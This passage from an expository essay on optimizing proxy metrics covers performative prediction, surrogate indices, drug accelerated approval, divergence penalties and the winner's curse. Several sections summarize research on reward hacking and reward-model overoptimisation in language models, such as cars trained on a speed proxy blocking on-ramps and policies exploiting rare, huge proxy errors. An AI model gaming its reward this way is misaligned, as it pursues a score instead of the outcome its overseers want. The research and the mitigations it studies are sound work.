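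Retraining can also fail to settle when people respond abruptly to a small change in the forecast. Suppose everyone avoids a road if the model predicts congestion of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes it otherwise. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. That fills the road, so retraining gives 1 again, and the forecast keeps alternating.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank, using credit records of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy, but these changes didn't affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and failed to settle when they were easy. The guarantee that retraining will settle appears conservative. It covers only sensitivities below about 0.03 in this set-up,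 but retraining settled at a sensitivity of 25 in a later version of the simulation.

#### A stable model can be the worst one

A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case where retraining converges to a stable model that is the worst one available. With numbers chosen for convenience, the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the data respond so that *z* = 0.8θ. Each retraining sets θ to the current value of *z*, so θ moves toward 0. Once the data respond, the loss is −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

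| Retraining | New θ | Loss on the current data | Loss after the data respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | −0.30 |
| First | 0.80 | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| Second | 0.64 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Third | 0.51 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining appears to lower the loss slightly, but raises it once the data respond. The process meets the convergence condition because ε = 0.8 is less than γ/β = 1, but it converges to θ = 0, where the loss is highest.

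Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. This bound is reassuring when people respond weakly to the model, but in the example from Miller and colleagues it is too loose to rule anything out.

The problem can't be detected from a stable model's data alone. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking that a model is stable requires only the data it produces, but checking that it is the best requires knowing what data every other model would produce. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how the data change in response to the model and taking that into account when choosing one. Estimating this requires deliberately deploying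 different models, which is another reason to keep some variation.

The best model in this theory is the one with the lowest prediction error, which need not produce a good target outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and best models with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, although the true chance is then only 77%, because raising the forecast makes the coin more predictable. A bank could lower its error in the same way by pushing doubtful borrowers into default.

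### When people respond slowly

Perdomo and colleagues assume that people respond fully to each model before the next one arrives. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response also depend on the previous state of the data. Its condition for convergence is stricter, ε < γ/(β + γ), where ε now limits the response to both the model and the previous data.

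In one of their examples, β and γ are equal, and the outcome in each round is 1 + ε × (the previous outcome) + ε × (the forecast). The original condition would allow any ε below 1, but retraining settles only if ε is below 0.5. If ε is 0.6, raising the forecast by 1 point raises the outcome by 0.6 points in the first round. If the forecast then stays fixed, the outcome rises by another 0.36 points in the second round and 0.22 in the third, and the total rise approaches 1.5 points. Each change to the forecast therefore causes a larger one, but an analyst who measured only the first response would conclude that retraining was safe.

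Brown and colleagues found that waiting for people to finish responding before retraining isn't always worth the time. They simulated three groups of loan applicants, one responding to the current rule, one to the previous rule and one to the rule before that. The rule settled sooner when it was retrained every round than every third round, although waiting took fewer retrainings at the two weaker response strengths. They also note that repeated retraining only exploits existing knowledge, without exploring.

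*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea of stability to data that depend on every model deployed so far, as when listeners' tastes reflect years of music recommendations. A sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that actually appeared. Other models might still have led to better data.

In the models of Perdomo, Brown and their colleagues, people's behaviour adjusts with a delay, but the bank sees who defaulted after every round. A real lender may wait years for that information while borrowers are still adapting, and the models' convergence conditions don't cover both delays at once.

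#### Estimating the later response early

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) uses the data's early movement to estimate where it will settle, instead of waiting, and searches for the best model, not just a stable one. Earlier methods for finding the best model would have had to leave each trial model in place for many rounds.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* applies a related idea to product changes. A surrogate index like Athey and colleagues' predicts the later effects of a treatment that has ended, such as a training course, but a new ranking formula keeps affecting users while it is in place. The method therefore uses a short experiment to estimate how users' behaviour at one time, together with continued exposure to the change, leads to their later behaviour. It then applies this relationship repeatedly to predict behaviour after the experiment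 ends.

The paper tests the method on two long experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. It treats the first part of each experiment as the short test and predicts the rest. Averaged over both, the method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed the effect would stay constant. This evidence concerns prediction only. The method also works only if the pattern of change seen in the experiment continues. If users lose trust only after a year, a few weeks of data won't show it, so real long-run outcomes are still needed.

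### Retraining against people who game the rule

Björkegren and colleagues use the term "industry approach" for secrecy combined with periodic retraining. Before their field experiment in Kenya, they simulated this approach with three behaviours, the most predictive of which was also the easiest to fake. The simulated people responded fully to each new rule, and an ordinary regression on all the data so far then produced the next rule.

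| Rule | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Original regression | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Retrained three times | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Rule based on the true manipulation costs | 1.94 |

Judging by the simulation's parameters, a rule that ignored behaviour and gave everyone the average would have an error of about 10. The first two rules are therefore far worse than using no signal. After that, retraining helps a great deal, mostly in the early rounds. But if each round took 26 weeks, the third retraining would come after a year and a half and the hundredth after 50 years.

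When the rule was retrained on only the latest data, its weights never settled. If it gave a high weight to the behaviour that was easy to fake, people faked it and it stopped being predictive. The next rule gave that behaviour a low weight, so people stopped faking it and it looked predictive again.

Björkegren and colleagues chose the parameters to show how badly the usual methods can fail, so the size of the early errors is weak evidence of what a typical lender would face. Their result for a rule based on inaccurate cost estimates is more useful. The rule's error fell from 10.8 to 4.4 after one retraining and 2.5 after two. Even a rough model of manipulation avoided the two disastrous rounds, and recalibration then corrected much of the remaining error.

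### Reward models retrained in rounds

Developers of language models can go through the loop much faster. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, each with three steps:

1. The latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, on these choices.
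3. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters to raise the proxy's score.

Each new proxy therefore learns from answers in the region that the optimizer has just reached.

The gap between the proxy's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance with every method of choosing the proxy's training data, if the language model restarted from its original version.

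Training each proxy on the data from all rounds worked best. Part of this advantage probably came from having more data, which Gao and colleagues had already found to reduce overoptimization. But proxies trained only on the latest round's data also did much better than the first proxy, using no more data. So training on the optimizer's current answers seems to help even without additional data.

For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. Even in later rounds, the two distributions diverged again when the language model moved far from its starting point.

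#### Where each round starts

After retraining the proxy, the developers have to choose which language model to optimize next. Wolf and colleagues compared three choices:

| Starting point for each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model | Most robust, but discards earlier progress |
| The latest optimized model | Got worse after overoptimizing again in the second round |
| A blend of the latest model and its own starting point | Improved steadily, but could not rescue the worst runs |

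Models that continued from the latest version had an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimization had made their answers less varied, so the better proxy had a narrower range of answers to score. Correcting the proxy therefore did not undo what the models had learned from the faulty one.

The blended method did better with a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues think that with more rounds it might match restarting. All these models are small, and the gold model supplies its judgements immediately, whereas four rounds with a six-month outcome would take two years. The experiment is second-grade evidence that recalibration can reduce overoptimization when a simulated truth is available on demand.

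### Google's measurements of users who learn to ignore ads

Showing more ads usually raises revenue immediately, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 3% at first, but users gradually become 5% less likely to click. Revenue eventually falls about 2% below its original level (1.03 × 0.95 ≈ 0.98). A company that measured only the first few weeks would see a gain and launch the extra ads.

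*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning on its search pages. One group of users saw the changed ads every day of the experiment. Each day, a new random group also saw them, for that day only. Both groups saw the same kind of ads on any given day, so a difference in how often they clicked had to come from what the first group had learned.

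Google then looked for short-term measurements that predicted the learned response. Ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads linked to helped predict it, and a model based on such measurements gave an early estimate of the long-run effect. Google used that estimate to judge later changes. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the work led Google to give quality more weight in its ad auction and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

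This is recalibration with a real delay, since behaviour measured over a long period changed the criterion for later decisions. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that the approach requires specially designed experiments and strong assumptions about the shape of the learning curve. The account also comes from the company itself and concerns one kind of learning, so it can't show whether the new criterion missed some other slow effect.

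### Cancer drugs approved before the outcome is known

Under *accelerated approval*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. This gives patients earlier access to effective drugs, along with some ineffective ones.

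Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approved cancer uses for more than five years each. After a median of 6.3 years, the results were:

| Status of the approval | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still awaiting a decision | 7 (15%) |

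After five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of the 46 uses (43%). For the other 26, the benefit predicted by the surrogate remained unproven, though some trials were unfinished and others may have missed a modest benefit.

Confirmation often relied on another surrogate instead of the target outcome. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval in the wider study, 19 were based on longer overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate. Like a 13-week check on a 26-week outcome, confirmation with a second surrogate is faster but doesn't test whether that surrogate predicts the target outcome.

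Approval can also make the confirmatory trial harder to run. Patients who can get the new drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them the old one, so random variation in treatment becomes scarcer just when the regulator needs it. A US law of December 2022 addresses this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It also requires progress reports about every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals.

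These rules correct decisions about individual drugs. They recalibrate the surrogate only if regulators use the accumulated results to decide which surrogates to accept next time, and for which treatments.

### Can the loop keep up?

Recalibration protects later decisions, so its value depends on how much damage the earlier ones do. The CAST trial corrected doctors' trust in suppressing extra heartbeats, but only after the drugs had raised the death rate among the patients who took them. Wolf and colleagues could restart their language model from its original version. A company can also return to an old ranking formula, but it can't bring back users who have left or restore the trust of those who stayed. When a change is easy to reverse, such as the size of a discount, it may be acceptable to be wrong for six months in order to learn. When the harm is irreversible, preventing it has to take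 priority over recalibration.

The long-term outcomes available for recalibration are also a selected sample, because companies tend to stop the experiments with the largest early effects. Suppose a company runs two experiments to completion, with predicted gains of 1 and 2 points, and both predictions prove right. It stops a third, with a predicted gain of 10 points, and launches the change before measuring its long-term effect. Recalibrating on the first two confirms the proxy, but optimization would pick the third, whose prediction is the most likely to be wrong.

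A company could reduce this bias by choosing at random which experiments run to the end, regardless of their early results. It would have to leave some users on versions that look harmful, or keep others from versions that look excellent. This may be tolerable when testing a website's layout but often isn't when testing a drug. If researchers must stop the worst cases early for safety, they will have the least long-term data on those cases when they recalibrate the proxy.

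After each correction, the optimizer searches again. If a proxy has ten separate faults and each round exposes one, a six-month wait for outcomes means five years of corrections. Whether the corrections ever end depends on the faults. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, people could change only three behaviours, so with retraining on all the data, new faults gradually stopped appearing. The language models of Wolf and colleagues could write almost anything, and some overoptimization survived every round. Those models were no more capable in the fourth round than in the first, whereas an optimizer that improves between rounds can find faults that earlier outcomes gave no reason to look for.

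## Using the four structures together and limiting how hard they are optimized

Because optimization keeps exposing new faults in a proxy, it makes sense to combine defences, and the four structures can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Recalibration uses real outcomes to set the weights of a surrogate index. Signals that are hard to fake keep those weights valid for longer, which matters when outcomes arrive slowly. Long-run outcomes can also reveal an error that all the early signals share. But the structures also interfere with one another.

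### Where the structures conflict

A mediator is useful only if a team's changes can move it. A protected signal should ideally resist only faking, but signals that are hard to fake are often hard to move at all. For example, paid renewals are hard to fake, but few product changes shift them enough to detect in a week. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 50 test arms at Netflix. About 60% of the arms had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays, which are closer to long-term engagement. A team that trusts only the signals that are harder to move may end up choosing changes based on noise.

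Adding a signal can make one way of gaming the index less effective but may introduce an easier one. In the manipulation-cost model, with a reward of 1 per point, a signal with weight *w* and cost *c* inflates the index by *w*²/*c*. A single signal with a weight of 1 and a cost of 20 inflates it by 0.05. If the team moves 30% of the weight to a new signal with a cost of 0.5, the total inflation rises to 0.20. The new signal may still be worth adding, but only if it provides enough extra information about the outcome.

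Recalibration requires exploration, which reduces performance somewhat and conflicts with caution about unfamiliar actions. The proxy is least reliable for those actions, so observing their outcomes would correct it most.

Secrecy protects a signal from people who would game it, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the signal still works. A company could show the index's weights to an independent auditor and hide them from the teams whose work is being scored. This would help less against a learning system, which can infer the weights from the scores it receives.

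### Choosing how hard to optimize

How hard to optimize a proxy is also a design choice, because a proxy that helps under mild optimization can do harm under strong optimization, as in the five-output example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

A team can reduce optimization pressure by testing fewer candidates, stopping early or penalizing departures from past behaviour. Language model developers usually use such a penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model as the most popular variant in 2026.

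*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains when such a penalty works. It starts from a *reference policy*, such as the way people already drive or the way a chatbot answers before optimization. A *correlated proxy* is one whose correlation *r* with the true reward is above zero in the situations the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

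In one traffic simulation, average speed was a correlated proxy for short commutes, because traffic normally moves faster when commutes are shorter. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

#### A bound on the loss

Let *G* be the proxy's gain over the reference policy, and let *D* be the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. To calculate *D*, divide how often each situation and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurred under the reference, subtract 1, and average over the new policy's behaviour. A policy confined to half of past behaviour has a *D* of 1, and one confined to a hundredth of it has a *D* of 99. With gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw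 and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ [*G* − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)]/*r*.

The proxy is the sum of a part that tracks the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it. A policy with divergence *D* can raise the average of any quantity by at most √*D* standard deviations. The uncorrelated part can therefore contribute at most √((1 − *r*²)*D*) to the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the part that tracks the true reward.

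Suppose *r* = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. If *D* is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If *D* is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound reaches zero at a *D* of about 2.8, above which it no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen.

The bound has two practical limits. First, *D* is infinite for an action the reference policy never takes, so the bound gives no guarantee for a company's first weekly notification. Second, estimating *r* requires true outcomes.

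#### How well the penalty worked

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulations. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation, so it can miss large differences that build up from small changes in action. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty below also compares how often each situation occurs under the two policies. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

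| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

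The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four simulations. It captured about 85% of the available improvement in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic one. The pandemic proxy left out the political consequences of lockdowns, and a penalty for departing from past behaviour can't supply information that the proxy lacks.

These results are second-grade evidence, and they probably overstate how well the penalties work, because the table shows each penalty at the strength that did best on the true reward. A team that waits six months for outcomes couldn't tune a penalty this way.

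Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid needing true rewards to set the penalty. They train a policy to do well under the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is partly expected because they optimized for that measure. In the chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

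When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Liu and colleagues' method also shows which weights would hurt the policy most, which could help a team decide which signal to drop. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the reference policy never did, because the network that estimated the frequencies had too little training. Limiting departure from the reference policy therefore depends on measuring that departure accurately.

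### When rare errors are very large

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an error, and considers how the chance of a large error shrinks with its size. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, this chance shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential.

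An optimizer can then raise the average proxy score by very rarely producing a huge error. Each row of the table below shows a case where error alone raises the average score by at least 1. The heavy-tailed errors exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

| Minimum size of error | How often the policy produces it | KL, normal errors | KL, heavy-tailed errors | χ², heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
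| 10 | 1 in 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Exploiting larger and rarer errors takes more KL divergence when errors are normally distributed but less when they are heavy-tailed, so in the heavy-tailed case the KL penalty hardly discourages it. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than that model. They don't claim that training will always find these policies.

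The χ² divergence rises in this example, so a limit on it would stop the policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for some kinds of heavy tail, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how much the proxy score can be inflated. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes a logarithmic version of χ².

Existing reward models may not have this problem. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 generated texts with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for unusual sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

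Light-tailed errors aren't enough to keep a proxy reliable under optimization if the size of the error depends on the true value. Suppose a proxy scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but is very noisy for mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers that the noise happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall.

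*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how stronger optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the true value's. Capping each signal's contribution to the index is a simple defence, but it also hides real extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where capping the reward would remove the system's incentive to avoid very large losses.

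### The winner's curse

A team that picks the best-scoring of many options tends to overestimate its value, even when the only source of error is ordinary noise. This is known as the *winner's curse*. If a team tests 100 changes that have no effect, and measures each with a standard error of 1 point, the best one will appear to gain about 2.5 points.

Policies that target individuals make the problem worse because there are so many to choose from. Teams commonly respond by choosing a policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that this gives an unbiased estimate but doesn't help find a better policy. The estimate is often too noisy to show any improvement.

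The noise arises because analysts evaluate a new policy on old data by giving more weight to people who happened to receive the treatment the new policy would have chosen. If the old experiment gave a discount to 2% of people and the new policy would give it to everyone, the estimate uses only that 2%, and each person stands in for 50.

Bastani and colleagues therefore choose policies by both their expected improvement and their expected *z*-score (the improvement divided by its standard error). Their method calculates the best trade-offs between the two, and the decision-maker picks one. The policy with the highest *z*-score stays close to the old one and makes a small but statistically detectable improvement. It adjusts each person's chance of getting a treatment instead of assigning treatments outright. They test the method in simulations.

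Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend staying close to past behaviour, but their concern is that the proxy stops tracking the outcome. Bastani and colleagues are concerned that the data can't confirm a gain on the proxy. Even a confirmed gain on the proxy doesn't show that the outcome improved.

The same curse affects the choice of proxy. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, compare launch rules by the total gain they would have produced in past experiments. Like Provenzano, they split each experiment's users to remove shared noise, picking the winner on one part and measuring its gain on the other. Using this method on 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new rule would raise the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

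### Blending the proxy with the target metric

Sometimes a company can already see the target metric, but too noisily to rely on it. Chou proposes scoring each change by a weighted average of its measured effects on the proxy and the target. For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + *z*²)2Ω/*n*)<sup>−1</sup>Γ.

Here Σ contains the variances and covariances of true effects across past experiments, and Ω contains those of the noise among users. The number of users in each group is *n*, and *z* is the threshold for statistical significance. Γ is the covariance of each metric's true effect with the target's true effect. The noise term shrinks as *n* grows, so the weight shifts to the target. A better proxy has a larger covariance with the target, which shifts weight back to the proxy.

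The table applies the formula to the settings in Chou's simulations, where the correlation is between true effects on the proxy and on the target.

| Users per group | Weight on proxy, correlation 0.8 | Weight on proxy, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 2% |

In these simulations, true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the target, so even an 11% weight gives the proxy considerable influence.

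At Netflix, with about 5 million users per group, the formula put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. With 25 million, it put about 90% on plays. The blend had a higher estimated return than either metric alone at every experiment size in the data. If a change affects the proxy but not the target, a rule that uses only the proxy is also more likely to launch it in a larger experiment, because a larger experiment measures the effect on the proxy more precisely.

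Chou's method requires measurements of the target outcome during the experiment. If that outcome takes six months, a team can use the principle only once the first outcomes arrive.

### A worked design

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. An online language course gains 20,000 subscribers a week, and 40% of them are still paying after 26 weeks. The company wants to raise that share, but it has to choose changes based on subscribers' first seven days. It sets up the following design:

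- The mediator is the number of lessons completed, because practice leads to progress and progress gives people a reason to stay. In past long experiments, each extra lesson raised six-month retention by 2 percentage points.
- The quality signal is a rating out of 10 that outside teachers give to a sample of lessons. Each extra point is worth 4 percentage points of retention.
- The index leaves out app opens. They predict retention, but a notification can raise them at almost no cost.
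- The mix of lesson types may not depart from the past mix by a *D* of more than 0.12. Review lessons, which repeat old vocabulary, used to make up 10% of lessons, so they can rise to about 20%.
- For each change that it launches, the company withholds the change from a random 5% of new subscribers and follows them for 26 weeks.

The company also chooses changes on one half of its test users and forecasts their effects on the other half. It launches anything with a forecast gain of at least 0.5 points. Three changes are ready to test:

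| Change | Lessons | Quality | App opens | Forecast effect on retention | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer explanations | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Evening reminders | +0.1 | 0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Twice as many review lessons | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Leaving out app opens keeps the company from launching the reminders. If the index had also given opens a weight of 0.8, the reminders would have had the highest forecast, at 2.6 points.

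The extra review lessons game the index. They are easy, so learners finish more of them, but learners make less progress and lose interest after a few months. The early safeguards don't stop the launch:

| Safeguard | When it acts | Effect on the review lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out app opens | Before testing | None |
| Quality signal | Day 7 | Lowers the forecast from 1.2 to 0.8 |
| Splitting the test users | Day 7 | None, because the gain on the index is real |
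| Limit on departure | At launch | Keeps review lessons at 20%, when the index would favour more |
| 5% holdout | From week 26 | Shows that retention has fallen |

#### When the company finds out

The first outcomes arrive in week 26, but they are too noisy to be conclusive. With 1,000 people in that week's holdout and 19,000 others, the difference in retention has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a true loss of 1 point would look like a gain about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual significance level, the company needs outcomes from 20 weekly groups, which it won't have until week 45. By then it has lost about 8,550 subscribers who would otherwise still have been paying at six months.

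The company can act sooner by blending the forecast with the outcomes. Suppose its past forecasts typically missed by 1 point. Weighting each source by its precision puts 28% of the weight on the outcomes after one weekly group and 54% after three. If the outcomes match the true effect, the blended estimate falls from +0.8 to +0.3 in week 26 and to −0.2 in week 28. Dropping the change then limits the loss to about 5,300 subscribers. But if the company has searched hard for changes with high forecasts, the forecast errors are probably larger than usual, and the blend gives the forecast too much weight.

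The limit on departure makes the harm slower to detect but much smaller. Without it, the company might have raised review lessons to 60%. If the harm grew in proportion, retention would have fallen by 5 points. One weekly group would usually be enough to detect such a large fall, but the company would have lost about 24,700 subscribers by week 26.

The safeguards also reduce the benefit of good changes. Withholding the clearer explanations from 1,000 people a week means about 15 fewer subscribers from each weekly group. If review lessons had been as helpful as they turned out to be harmful, retention would have been 4 points lower with the limit than without it.

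After dropping the change, the company can count review lessons separately from new ones. The holdout now provides evidence about how much a review lesson is worth, which the earlier experiments did not.

The limit on *D* doesn't help with a new type of lesson, because its past frequency is zero. The company could instead give the new type to 10% of new subscribers at first and wait for the outcomes. If it lowered retention by 5 points, the company would lose 2,600 subscribers by week 26. The company would also measure the effect more precisely than with a 5% holdout, because the smaller group would have 2,000 people a week instead of 1,000. The drawback is that good new types of lessons would reach most subscribers half a year late.

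### The closest tests so far

No published study appears to have tested the full combination against an outcome that takes months to arrive. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) comes closest, combining a surrogate, exploration and a limited number of checks on the true outcome. After each action, the algorithm uses the surrogate to determine whether to measure the true outcome too. It checks more often when the policies under consideration would choose different actions, and when the surrogate leaves more uncertainty.

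The algorithm corrects the surrogate's predictions with the outcomes it checks. If it checks a case with probability ρ, it learns from

prediction + (outcome − prediction)/ρ

when it checks and from the prediction alone when it doesn't. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.6, the true outcome is 0.4 and ρ is 10%. The algorithm learns from 0.6 nine times in ten and from −1.4 otherwise, which averages 0.4. A bad surrogate therefore makes learning noisier without biasing it.

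Fewer checks still mean slower learning. With *T* decisions and *B* checks, the bound on total loss compared with the best policy grows with 1 + √(*T*/*B*). Checking 5% of decisions gives a bound about 2.7 times as large as checking all of them. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on *T*/*B* in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

In simulations with 100,000 decisions and 3,000 checks, the algorithm lost less than four simpler methods for choosing what to check. On video-viewing data, where the surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, using the surrogate to choose checks helped most when 4–8% of decisions could be checked. But the true outcome was available immediately on request, nobody was gaming the surrogate, and nothing limited how far the algorithm could depart from past behaviour.

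*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) adds a check for groups of users in which a proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term metric. In 80 simulated tests, the resulting launch decisions agreed with the long-term metric about 98% of the time. Choosing proxies by correlation alone did equally well, and so would launching every change, because 79 of the 80 changes improved the long-term metric.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses imperfect early indicators to choose recommendations while the long-term rewards are still arriving. But *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes that almost all work on surrogates concerns a single action followed by a delayed outcome. It found very little work on predicting the long-term value of policies that include new actions, which are the ones a strong optimizer is most likely to find.
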